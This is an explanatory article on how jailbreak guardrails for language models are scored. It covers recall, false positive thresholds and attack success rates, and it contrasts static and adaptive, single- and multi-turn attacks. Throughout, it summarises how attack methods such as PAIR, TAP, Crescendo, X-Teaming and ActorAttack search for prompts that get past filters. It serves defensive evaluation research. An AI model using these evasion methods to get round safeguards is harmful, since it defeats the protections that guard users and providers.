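# Combining single-turn and adaptive multi-turn attacks in one guardrail score

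## What a guardrail is and how its detection score is computed

Developers train large language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is a way around that refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defines it more broadly as any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, which often include more than the model's own training. Many providers also run a guardrail, a separate filter that checks the model's inputs or outputs and allows or blocks them. The model that the guardrail protects is called the target model. When the guardrail blocks something, the user usually gets a stock refusal, though requests blocked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 go to a less capable model instead.

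To grade a guardrail, a tester runs attacks and harmless prompts through it and counts its mistakes. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to count and which guardrail setting to use.

### Where the filter sits

The survey *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"; Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails by when they act. A pre-processing guardrail checks the prompt before it reaches the target model. This saves computation when a prompt is blocked, but the guardrail has to infer the likely answer from the prompt alone. A post-processing guardrail checks the model's answer, often together with the prompt. An intra-processing guardrail acts while the model is running and examines its internal activations or gradients rather than its text.

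This last kind also scores an interaction and returns a verdict, though it fits the idea of an outside filter a little loosely. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the approach to probes, small classifiers that researchers first used to find out what information a model's activations contain. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small external classifier. However, only someone who can read the model's internals can run a probe.

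Products combine these positions. Anthropic's filters, for instance, can block a request before or after Claude responds, according to its support pages. Scoring a combination requires a rule for when an attack counts as detected. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) counts an attack as detected if either the input filter or the output filter flags it. If the same rule decides what to block, a harmless prompt has two chances to be blocked by mistake.

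Guardrails also differ in how much text they check at once. Wang and colleagues distinguish token-level filters, which check words or fragments, from sequence-level filters, which check a whole prompt or response, and session-level filters, which check the conversation. The difference matters when an attacker spreads a request over several messages that each look harmless. However, the session-level guardrails in Wang and colleagues' tests are those that read the user's input together with the model's output, which may not include a long transcript.

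Seeing even just the prompt alongside the answer seems to help a guardrail. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could beat a pair of separate input and output filters by scattering a request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that made no sense without the question. They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Human attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 queries against the old system and 2 in about 226,000 against the new one, roughly half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the new system's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities and the two systems guarded different target models.

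### From four counts to a score

Take a small invented test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts. The guardrail flags 80 of the attacks and, by mistake, 10 of the harmless prompts. This gives what statisticians call a confusion table:

| | Flagged | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 10 | 90 | 100 |

All the usual scores come from these four cells.

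- **Recall** is the share of attacks that the guardrail flags: 80/100, or 80%.
- **Miss rate** is the share of attacks that it allows: 20/100, or 20%.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that it flags: 10/100, or 10%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged items that really are attacks: 80/90, or 88.9%.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.842 here.

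Recall is also called "true positive rate" or "detection success rate", and *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guardrails on reasoning models, uses "false negative rate" for the miss rate. Recall and miss rate always sum to one, so the 96.15% recall and 3.85% miss rate that *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports for its guardrail on a set of jailbreak prompts are a single finding.

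Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of 19 guardrails, reports recall, false positive rate and F1 together for roughly this reason. A low false positive rate can also mislead when read without recall. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, while JBShield rejected one and GradSafe three, but Llama Guard also stopped more attacks. The paper attributes the other two filters' low rates to more permissive detection rules.

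F1 combines two kinds of error into one number. It leaves out the harmless prompts that the guardrail correctly allowed, and it changes with the proportion of attacks in the test set. It also has more than one version. *GuardrailAgent* computes one F1 for attacks and another for harmless prompts, then averages them, weighted by class size. For the four counts in the table above, the F1 for harmless prompts is 0.857 and the weighted score is 0.850, slightly higher than the ordinary F1.

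### The threshold

Most guardrails produce a score for each item, and flag the item if its score exceeds a threshold. Nothing in the detector fixes where that threshold should be. Suppose the developer of the invented guardrail tries three settings:

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 92 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 78.6% | 0.848 |
| Middle | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 88.9% | 0.842 |
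| High | 60 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 96.8% | 0.741 |

Every row shows the same detector at a different threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless prompts. The first two rows have nearly the same F1, although one blocks 2.5 times as many harmless prompts as the other.

Comparing two guardrails by recall requires a stated false positive rate that is the same for both. Suppose a competitor advertises 85% recall, which is higher than the recall in the middle row, but its false positive rate is 25%. Its product is worse than the first guardrail, which catches 92% of attacks at that rate.

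*SALLIE* (2026) describes two versions of one detector, built on different models, that make opposite trade-offs between missed attacks and false alarms. On attacks delivered through images, one version missed none but raised false alarms on 11% of harmless items, while the other raised no false alarms but missed 29% of the attacks. It is hard to say which is better without knowing how much harm a false alarm does.

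The usual remedy is to fix the false positive rate first. For a 5% rate, the tester scores a set of harmless prompts and puts the threshold at the score that only 5% of them exceed. This works as long as the harmless prompts resemble what users send. When they don't, the false positive rate can rise well above 5%. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set a 5% threshold on a curated collection of instructions and applied it to harmless prompts from real users. One detector, which follows a prompt's internal representation through the layers of the target model, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real users' prompts, depending on the model.

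With Llama-2 as the target model, the curated threshold gave that detector an average recall of 96.5% over twelve attack methods and a false positive rate of 23.6% on real users' prompts. After Tehabsim and colleagues reset the threshold on real-user prompts, the false positive rate fell to 5.4% and recall fell to 57.0%. For one of the twelve methods, raising the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% raised recall from 11.4% to 100%. The attacks were all published prompts, replayed without adapting them to the detector, so an attacker who did adapt might evade it more often.

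Matching thresholds after the fact also has problems. *Gate AI* (2026), a vendor's evaluation of its own detector, sets the detector's threshold to match each competitor's published false positive rate. It chooses that threshold using the same test items it scores, which the paper acknowledges slightly inflates the result. Where a competitor published no rate for certain attack datasets, the vendor set its own threshold to a 1% false positive rate instead, so those comparisons are not matched.

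Developers of deployed systems also choose a point on the curve. Anthropic set Fable 5's cybersecurity filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin" against missing dangerous ones. A better detector can block fewer harmless requests without missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after the company rewrote the rules behind its biology filter and retrained it, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in testing. Some of that drop came from allowing more requests and some from telling harmless and risky questions apart more accurately, but the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

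Published rates also use different denominators. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of production traffic. That figure is a share of all requests and counts any harmful ones the filter was right to stop, so it is not strictly a false positive rate.

### From a missed prompt to a successful attack

A prompt that slips past the guardrail has not yet done any harm, because the target model may still refuse it. Wang and colleagues build this into their definition of success. Let P be the attacker's prompt, R the target model's response and G the harmful objective. With a guardrail that inspects the prompt, the attack succeeds only when

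Assess(guardrail, P) = allow **and** JUDGE(R, G) = True.

Assess is the guardrail's verdict, and JUDGE is a classifier that returns True if the response meets the objective. For a guardrail that inspects the output, R replaces P in the first condition.

The two conditions lead to two measurements. Wang and colleagues' "pass guardrail rate" is the miss rate, and concerns the filter. The attack success rate, or ASR, concerns the filter and the target model together. In the invented test, 20 of 100 attacks passed the guardrail. If the target model then complied with 5 of those, the miss rate is 20% and the ASR is 5%. For an input filter, the relation is

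ASR = miss rate × share of the allowed attacks that succeed.

The target model's ASR without a guardrail is generally the wrong value for the second factor. For example, the unprotected model might comply with 30 of 100 attacks, while the guardrail catches 80. If those 80 include all 30, the protected system has an ASR of zero. If the 20 attacks the guardrail misses all belong to the 30, the ASR is 20%. The result depends on how often the filter and the model fail on the same prompts. A filter that catches only attacks the model would have refused anyway can have fairly high recall without lowering the ASR.

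A filter's miss rate can be much higher than the system's ASR. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a filter that looks for unnatural text let through 95.8% of attacks on average, but the system's ASR was only 23.9%, about the same as for the target model alone. For output filters in the same tests, the miss rate equals the ASR, because a refusal contains nothing harmful to miss. The target model's refusals therefore lower an output filter's miss rate but not an input filter's, so comparing the two rates makes the input filter look worse than it is.

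ASR also depends on the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Measuring an input filter's recall doesn't require a judge, because the tester already knows which prompts are attacks. Judges and guardrails are easy to confuse, partly because the same model can serve as either, as versions of Llama Guard have. A guardrail runs during the interaction and can block it, while a judge scores the result afterwards.

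Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the judge from the criterion it stands in for, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a written policy. Judges are often poor stand-ins, and studies use different criteria. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate responses from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as success. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, also used a five-point scale, but treated any response scoring 3 or higher as harmful, including partial answers with heavy caveats.

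Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had already marked as harmful. People agreed in 1,437 cases. On a balanced selection from this material, four other automatic judges did only slightly better than chance. The selection makes the result look bleaker than it would over all responses, since the easy refusals had already dropped out. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, kept refusals in one of two test sets and got a kinder picture: the best of six judges agreed with people on 92.3% of responses and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. (The work that introduced that judge also introduced the test set, which may have helped.)

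An attacker who can retry gets another chance of a judging error with each attempt. At an error rate of 5.8%, 20 failed attempts would produce at least one false success about 70% of the time if the errors were independent. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure, but Schwinn and colleagues found that an attack relying on mass resampling gained disproportionately from judges' mistakes. The judge can therefore inflate the ASR of a persistent attack more than that of a fixed prompt.

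Single-turn and adaptive multi-turn attacks often end up in the same average. IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* gives each guardrail one score over 40 datasets, with a top score of 86%. Wang and colleagues report a separate rate for each of nine attack methods, then an average over all nine. Some of these methods send every guardrail the same fixed list of prompts. Three others revise their prompts in response to the system under attack, so each guardrail faces different ones. What does a single figure mean when it covers both kinds of attack, and can it hide the attack that the guardrail handles worst?

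## Number of turns and adaptation are two different properties

Attacks differ in how many turns they take and in whether the attacker adapts to the responses of the system under test. Researchers often sort them by number of turns alone. Wang and colleagues, for instance, divide attacks into single-turn and multi-turn, which puts a list of prompts copied from the internet in the same group as a program that keeps rewriting its prompt until it works.

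A single-turn attack puts everything into one message. A multi-turn attack spreads it over several messages of one conversation, so the target model still has the earlier messages and its own replies in front of it. A static attack doesn't change once the test starts. An adaptive attack does change, because the attacker revises it in the light of the system's replies or design. Crossing the two properties gives four cells:

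| | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| **Single-turn** | A fixed list of prompts | PAIR, TAP |
| **Multi-turn** | Replayed transcripts, pre-written ActorAttack dialogues | Crescendo, X-Teaming |

The turns in a successful attack's transcript are easy to count, but adaptation is harder to spot because the transcript usually leaves out failed attempts.

### What each method observes, changes and stops at

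With a fixed list, the tester sends every prompt, records the results and stops. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, used ten popular templates from a jailbreak-sharing website this way, as a baseline for their own method. The templates were worded so distinctively that, in the researchers' view, a carefully designed filter could catch them.

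Their own method, PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), is both adaptive and single-turn. An attacker model writes a prompt for the attack goal, the target model answers, and a judge decides whether the answer counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, and writes a new prompt. The loop ends at the first success or after a set number of rounds. PAIR is adaptive because the attacker model works from the full history of failures, and single-turn because the target model gets each prompt in a new conversation.

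Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these loops for each goal, with at most three rounds per loop, so PAIR could send up to 90 queries per goal. The opening prompt of each loop doesn't depend on the target's replies, and they found that jailbreaks were most likely in the first or second round. Some of PAIR's success therefore probably comes from trying many different openings rather than from adapting to the target's replies.

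Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, extended PAIR into TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). In each round:

1. The attacker model writes four variations of every prompt still in play.
2. A second model, the evaluator, discards variations that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The target model answers the rest, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10.
4. The ten highest-scoring prompts go through to the next round.

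The search ends at a score of 10 or after ten rounds. How an adaptive attacker uses its queries can matter more than how many it has. Writing one variation instead of four cut the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo from 84% to 48%, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated the narrower search 40 times, which used more queries on average than the full method.

Static multi-turn attacks are either recordings of real attacks or scripts that a model wrote in advance. The Multi-turn Human Jailbreak dataset, for example, contains recordings of 537 successful conversations by professional testers. To replay one, a tester sends the recorded user messages in their original order, whatever the new target replies.

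ActorAttack can produce such scripts. In the pseudocode in *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), which calls the method ActorBreaker, an attacker model finds a subject connected to the attack goal, plans a chain of questions from that subject to the goal, and writes the questions by simulating the conversation with itself. It then sends them one at a time, and an optional monitor checks the replies. If the target refuses a question, the monitor removes it from the conversation and rewrites it, up to a retry limit. If the target has no information about the subject, the method abandons that chain. The dialogue is adaptive only when the monitor is on. Wang and colleagues took their 600 ActorAttack items from a published dataset, so the version they tested was static.

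Crescendo depends more on the target's replies. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe and automate this attack, which opens with a general, harmless-looking question and escalates gradually, each time referring back to what the model has just written. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used an automated version in which one model wrote the messages and another scored the replies. The attacker had at most ten turns and could backtrack up to ten times, withdrawing a refused message and trying a different one.

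*X-Teaming* (2025) divides the work among several models that plan the conversation, write the messages and check the replies. According to *ATTCK-R* (2026), which adapted the published code for its own tests, a verifier scores each reply from 1 (harmless) to 5 (a full jailbreak) and explains its score. An optimiser can rework the attacker's message up to four times per turn. The conversation stops at a full jailbreak or at the turn limit, which is seven by default.

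### Adaptive to which system?

Several common test designs are hard to place in the grid until one asks whose replies the attacker could react to.

Suppose a human attacker works out a conversation against one guardrail, and a tester later replays it against another. The attack was adaptive when the attacker created it, but the replay is static because nothing the new guardrail does can change the next message. A replay can succeed much less often than a new adaptive attack. TAP found prompts that broke GPT-4 Turbo for 42 of 50 attack goals. When Mehrotra and colleagues replayed those 42 prompts on Claude 3 Opus, 6 worked, whereas a new TAP run against Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 30 of the 50 goals. The gap was much smaller on GPT-4o, where 34 of the 42 replayed prompts worked and a new run succeeded on 47 of the 50 goals. A tester who has only the replay result can't tell how large the gap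 is.

Later messages in a replayed conversation may also refer to things the new target never wrote. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic rater to score, from 0 to 1, how naturally dialogues read in *MultiBreak*, their benchmark of 10,389 pre-written dialogues. The dialogues scored 0.947 with GPT-4.1 mini as the target and 0.706 with Llama 3.1 8B, while ActorAttack conversations produced live scored 0.879 and 0.756. A script can evidently read about as naturally as a live conversation, but it still can't adapt after a refusal.

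Sending one prompt up to ten times and stopping when it works is also static, because the attacker uses the replies only to decide when to stop, not to change the wording. Such an attack can still be effective. In Song and colleagues' tests, allowing ten tries instead of one raised the success rate of one set of scripted dialogues on a small DeepSeek model from 18.5% to 62.8%.

An attacker can also learn from one conversation and use what it learned in a new one, as PAIR does. Reading whole conversations does not help a guardrail detect PAIR, because each conversation contains a single message. Only a defender who keeps records across a user's conversations could connect the attempts. Backtracking can also hide failed attempts if the guardrail reads only the edited conversation.

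*Not All Turns Matter* (2026) tried to compare the two arrangements fairly by giving PAIR five queries, with the history hidden from the target, and multi-turn methods five turns. This roughly equalises the number of messages, but the target still has more text in its context in the multi-turn case, and the methods also write their prompts differently.

Finally, an attacker may adapt to the target model but not to the guardrail. Chao and colleagues tested two defences against PAIR by passing them prompts that PAIR had found on an undefended model, so the defences faced a static attack. Mehrotra and colleagues instead put Llama Guard inside TAP's loop, so the attacker saw blocked answers as refusals and could adapt to the guardrail. With GPT-4o as the target, TAP's success rate was 96% with the guardrail and 94% without it, but the average number of queries rose from 16.2 to 50.0 when the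 guardrail was added. A results column labelled only "PAIR" or "TAP" does not show which of these two procedures was used.

### Does the number of turns matter in itself?

To find out, a tester would have to vary the number of turns while keeping the wording, the feedback and the number of tries the same. Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, came close to this. They wrote requests that disguised harmful words, then sent each one as a single message and in pieces over several turns. Both versions were static, and each ran once. People labelled the results for 382 items across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

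The single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and the conversations 24.1%. Among cases where the model understood the request, the rates were 28.7% and 36.1%. This wider gap suggests that splitting a disguised request can confuse the model as well as get past its training. For some models, single messages worked better. Every request that worked on GPT-3.5 as a conversation also worked as a single message, and a third of the successful attacks on it worked only as a single message.

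Similar averages can hide disagreement over individual requests. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of successful attacks worked only as conversations and 8.3% only as single messages. Gibbs and colleagues treat the total, 50%, as a sign that the two formats expose different weaknesses. They may be right, but running each version once makes this hard to establish. If requests that succeed half the time were each sent twice in the same format, two-thirds of the pairs with at least one success would have exactly one. The imbalance toward conversations is better evidence than the total, but the percentages could come from as few as 12 successful attacks, with 5 working only as conversations and 1 only as a single message. With those counts, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about one time in five.

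The same study also ran guardrails on both versions. For a simple filter built on GPT-4, more turns made the attack easier to catch. The filter missed 14.1% of the single messages and none of the conversations. One likely reason is that Gibbs and colleagues considered an attack blocked if the guardrail flagged any message in it, so splitting a request gave the filter several chances. They applied the same rule to harmless conversations. NeMo Guardrails, also running on GPT-4, caught every multi-turn attack too, but it flagged 96.1% of completely harmless conversations. The simple filter flagged only 2.1% of those, but it flagged 35.7% of harmless conversations that contained alarming words.

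A 2025 study approached the question from the opposite direction. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took the 537 human conversations described above and condensed the user's messages from each into one, using three different layouts. They sent the original conversation and the condensed versions to four models and compared how often the answers were harmful:

| Target model | Conversation | Single message, range over three layouts | Best of the three layouts |
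|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The last column supports the paper's headline claim that single messages beat conversations by up to 17.5 percentage points. But for each conversation, that column takes the most harmful of three single-message answers, so it compares three tries with one. Ha and colleagues list this among their limitations. Comparing one layout at a time gives twelve results, six favouring the single message and six the conversation.

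For Llama Guard 3, the guardrail in the study, the choice of column reverses the conclusion. Llama Guard 3 missed 66.1% of the original conversations, between 56.6% and 58.5% of the single messages in any one layout, and 71.0% when an attacker could pick the best of three layouts. The paper concludes that condensed prompts are better at evading guardrails, but this holds only for an attacker who can try all three layouts.

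The judge also read only the last reply of each conversation, whereas the answer to a condensed message covered all the questions at once and so gave the judge more to find. But the dataset includes only attacks that had already succeeded as conversations, which favored that format. The condensed versions still did about as well, so the turns apparently weren't needed to deliver these attacks, though the human attackers may well have needed them to find wording that worked.

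*MultiBreak* and another automated attack, AutoAdv, seem to suggest the opposite. In *MultiBreak*, Song and colleagues report that their dialogues expose more weaknesses than single-turn prompts for the same goals, and that the gap grows with the number of turns. Neither the dialogues nor the single-turn prompts adapt during the test, and both get one try. But a different program, ADV-LLM, wrote the single-turn prompts, and the dialogues had been filtered to keep those that succeeded in at least 75% of trials across several models and judges. The two sets of attacks therefore differ in author and selection as well as number of turns. The largest gain, 44.8%, also comes from a group of categories that Song and colleagues picked because the single-turn prompts did worst there, which would tend to exaggerate the gain.

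A smaller experiment in the same paper used 50 new requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the original one-message requests succeeded 8.0% of the time, dialogues of two to six turns 20.8%, and dialogues of seven to ten turns 14.8%, so longer dialogues aren't always more successful. On the other two models, the longest dialogues did slightly better than the shorter ones. A model trained to attack rewrote the requests as dialogues, while the single messages were ordinary harmful requests, so some of the improvement may come from the rewriting.

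Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025), in *AutoAdv*, report a much bigger difference, with 86% success in up to five turns and 35% in one. Their attacker model sends the target a disguised request and, if that fails, uses the reply to write a follow-up in the same conversation. It stops at the first success. Going from one turn to five therefore changes three things at once: the conversation gets longer, the attacker gets feedback, and the attack has five chances to succeed instead of one.

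The extra tries could account for much of this. If five tries were independent and each had a 35% chance of success, at least one would succeed 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% of the time, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. But some goals are harder than others, so real tries at the same goal aren't independent, and plain repetition would probably succeed less than 88% of the time. Feedback or conversation history may account for the rest, but the result doesn't show how much either contributed. AutoAdv also reuses successful strategies on later goals, a kind of learning that the turn count doesn't capture.

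In the controlled comparisons, the number of turns has a modest effect, and its direction depends on the model or guardrail. The comparisons that show large effects also change other things. However, this evidence is mostly about static attacks, and an adaptive attacker such as Crescendo may benefit more from a conversation because it can build on each reply. Testing this would require running the same adaptive attacker with the same number of tries, once with the earlier messages visible to the target and once with them hidden.

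### What the label "multi-turn" tells a reader

Papers label PAIR inconsistently. *X-Teaming* lists it among its single-turn baselines, as do Wang and colleagues, while Reddy and colleagues discuss it under multi-turn attacks. The confusion is understandable because PAIR's attacker model carries on a long exchange. But the target never receives more than one message at a time, and Chao and colleagues, who introduced PAIR, left multi-turn conversations to future work.

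In its strict sense, "multi-turn" means that the attack arrived over several messages. This matters when testing a guardrail because the result may depend on whether the guardrail reads single messages or the whole conversation, and the tester has to decide whether one flagged message counts as catching the whole attack.

The label "multi-turn" doesn't indicate whether the attacker adapted during the conversation. The multi-turn group in Wang and colleagues' tests consists of ActorAttack, which has 600 published items, and X-Teaming, which is designed to adjust its messages as the conversation goes on. A guardrail trained on the published items could do well on ActorAttack and still fail against X-Teaming.

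The adaptive attack in such a pair will not necessarily score higher. When Song and colleagues gave X-Teaming a single attempt per goal, it succeeded 49.9% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, while their static dialogues reached 71.0%. But the dialogues had been chosen because they worked, and X-Teaming normally has a larger budget. *MT-JailBench* (2026) argues more generally that a higher success rate may reflect better prompts, a better policy for choosing the next move, or a bigger search. To interpret a multi-turn score, readers therefore need to know how many tries the attacker had and whether the guardrail was running while the attacker searched.

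## What counts as one attack: prompts, turns, conversations and attempts

Counting prompts is the same as counting attack goals when a tester uses a fixed list with one prompt per goal, but not in an adaptive attack, where the attacker may send dozens of prompts for a single goal. If the attack is a conversation, the tester can also count either whole conversations or the turns inside them. The choice of unit can change the same guardrail's score from almost perfect to zero.

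### One goal, sixty prompts

TAP, the tree search described above, sends 60 prompts in its first three rounds if its evaluator discards none as off topic: 4 in the first, 16 in the second and 40 in the third (four for each of the ten kept from the second). Suppose the guardrail flags the first 59, but the last gets through and elicits the harmful answer.

Recall is 59/60, or 98.3%, when counted by prompt, but 0% when counted by goal, because the attacker had one goal and achieved it. If the same thing happened for 100 goals, the guardrail would flag 5,900 of 6,000 prompts and the attacker would still achieve all 100 goals.

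Something close to this happened in Mehrotra and colleagues' test with Llama Guard inside TAP's loop. At an average of 50 queries per goal, about 98% of the queries failed while nearly every goal fell. (Some queries failed because Llama Guard blocked the answer, others because GPT-4o refused.)

The per-prompt figure still reflects how long the attacker had to search, because the search stops at its first success. A guardrail that first fails on the second prompt for every goal has a per-prompt recall of 50%, and one that first fails on the sixtieth has 98.3%. That difference matters if each query takes the attacker money or time. But the figure also depends on the attacker's skill. An attacker who adds another 60 hopeless prompts to the longer search raises the guardrail's recall to 99.2%. Averaging TAP's per-prompt recall with the recall on a fixed list therefore mixes the attacker's effort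 with the share of goals the guardrail protected.

### Scoring a conversation

Gibbs and colleagues' rule, under which one flagged message blocks the whole attack, is only one way to score a conversation. Other testers ask whether the guardrail flagged the harmful turn itself, or whether it raised the alarm before any harm was done. Take an invented attack of eight turns in which the target model gives the harmful answer on turn 6, and a guardrail that flags exactly one turn:

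| Turn flagged | Any turn flagged | Harmful turn flagged | Flagged before harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| 6 | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 8 | Caught | Missed | Missed |

The any-turn rule suits a product that ends the conversation at the first flag. Even then, it gives credit for a flag that comes too late, such as one on turn 8 when the attacker got the answer on turn 6. If the product blocks only the flagged message and lets the conversation continue, a flag on turn 2 may achieve little, because an attacker such as Crescendo can withdraw the message and try another.

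*NEXUS* (2026), a study of guardrails for agents (models that act through other software), scores whether the guardrail catches the harmful turn in a session. Its test has 95 unsafe sessions, where the danger builds up over several steps, and 25 legitimate ones. The guardrail caught none of the 95 harmful turns when it checked each turn alone and all 95 when it had memory of the session, with no false alarms either way. The researchers wrote the sessions themselves, so the perfect score probably overstates how well the guardrail works.

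*DreamGuard* (2026), also about agents, applies the before-harm rule by measuring the share of unsafe runs in which the guardrail intervenes strictly before the first hazardous step. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how early the warning comes. Three automatic judges classify each of the target's replies, and the target is counted as complying at the first reply that at least two judges label harmful. The detection lead is the number of that turn minus the number of the first turn the guardrail flagged.

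Five guardrails that check each turn separately had negative average leads on all three datasets, between −0.07 and −0.89 turns. The SafeDream detector, which accumulates evidence across turns, had leads of 1.06 to 1.20. The negative figures look worse than they are, because a guardrail with a lead of zero can still stop the harm by withholding the reply it flags. An average of −0.07 is compatible with many such detections.

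The lead also depends on how many judges must agree that a reply is harmful. If one vote is enough, the harm is counted as starting earlier, and SafeDream's average lead on the main dataset falls from 1.11 to −1.53. If all three judges must agree, it rises to 1.54. SafeDream stays ahead of the other methods at each setting, but whether it warns before the harm depends on how the tester defines harm.

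A guardrail that warns earlier can also raise more false alarms. One that flagged every opening message would have the longest possible lead. When Yan and colleagues removed the component that accumulates evidence, the lead rose to 1.49 turns, but the false positive rate also rose, from 7.9% to 13.8%.

Attacks that the guardrail never flags are also a problem for timing averages, because they have no detection turn. *DreamGuard* averages the number of steps gained only over the attacks it stopped in time, so a guardrail that stops one attack in a hundred, four steps early, scores four. A guardrail that detects only blatant attacks will also tend to detect them early. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a short detection time may simply reflect poor recall. Its own detector needed 4.24 turns on average and caught 83% of 210 multi-turn attacks.

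Some detectors give one verdict on the whole conversation, which avoids the question of timing. In *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) report 92.1% recall and a 2.8% false positive rate over 14,038 conversations for a detector of this type, which reads everything up to the user's last message. They also describe an early-warning mode, which would raise an alert as soon as the risk score crosses the threshold. The two modes can disagree if the score crosses the threshold and later falls back below it, so the published rates apply only to the final verdict.

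Hu and colleagues also note that some datasets label every conversation with an attempted jailbreak as an attack, while others label only those where the jailbreak succeeded. A guardrail that does not flag a jailbreak attempt that the target model refuses is therefore wrong under the first convention and correct under the second.

A guardrail that scores each turn must combine the scores somehow, and averaging them works poorly. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives the example of a conversation where every turn scores 0.5 and the blocking threshold is 0.7. The average stays at 0.5 however long the attacker persists, so the guardrail never blocks the conversation. Corll instead starts from the highest turn score and adds 0.45 times the share of suspicious turns, plus more for varied or escalating attacks. This conversation then scores 0.95, and the guardrail blocks it.

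This formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. It caught none of the attacks in SafeMTData, a collection of ActorAttack dialogues, because the filter looks for suspicious phrases and those dialogues use innocent language. Corll reports this but excludes the dataset from the 90.8% as a different kind of attack. The exclusion may fit the filter's purpose, but someone who reads only the 90.8% would not learn that the filter misses one kind of multi-turn attack every time.

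### How false alarms add up

When one flag is enough to block a conversation, every turn adds another chance of a false alarm. If the guardrail wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns and the turns are independent, a harmless 20-turn conversation has a 0.99²⁰, or 81.8%, chance of passing without a flag. The guardrail therefore blocks about 18% of such conversations. To block only 1% of them, it would have to flag only about one harmless turn in 2,000.

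Turns in a real conversation are rarely independent. A nurse asking about drug doses may trigger the filter repeatedly, while someone planning a holiday never does. If all the false alarms fell in the same 1% of conversations, the rate per conversation would stay at 1%. Most guardrails presumably fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

They can also do much worse than the formula predicts. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) tested two detectors on Gibbs and colleagues' requests, first as complete prompts and then turn by turn under the any-turn rule. One detector is an ordinary classifier, and the other, JDPI, compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples.

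| Detector and input | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, complete prompts | 10.67% | 1.23% |
| Classifier, turn by turn | 100% | 0% |
| JDPI, complete prompts | 10.98% | 9.86% |
| JDPI, turn by turn, current message only | 51.22% | 6.34% |
| JDPI, turn by turn, all user messages so far | 21.95% | 4.23% |

The classifier caught every attack because it flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones. The build-up of false alarms over several turns can't plausibly explain this alone, since at a false positive rate of 10.67% per turn, a conversation would need about 41 independent turns to reach a 99% chance of a false alarm. A likelier cause is that Qiu and Li chose the threshold using complete prompts, which differ from fragments of a conversation. Nearly half of the harmless conversations also deliberately contain alarming words, so ordinary users would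 probably trigger fewer false alarms. Still, two detectors with almost the same false positive rate on prompts had very different rates on conversations.

The remedy is to set the threshold on whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define a false alarm as any alarm at any point in a safe sequence, and then choose the threshold from a sample of labelled sequences. One of their procedures picks the most sensitive threshold for which

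(number of safe sequences with an alarm + 1) / (number of safe sequences + 1)

is no more than the chosen limit. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, at most four of them may set off an alarm. On average over such samples, the false alarm rate on new conversations then stays within the limit, provided they come from the same source as the sample.

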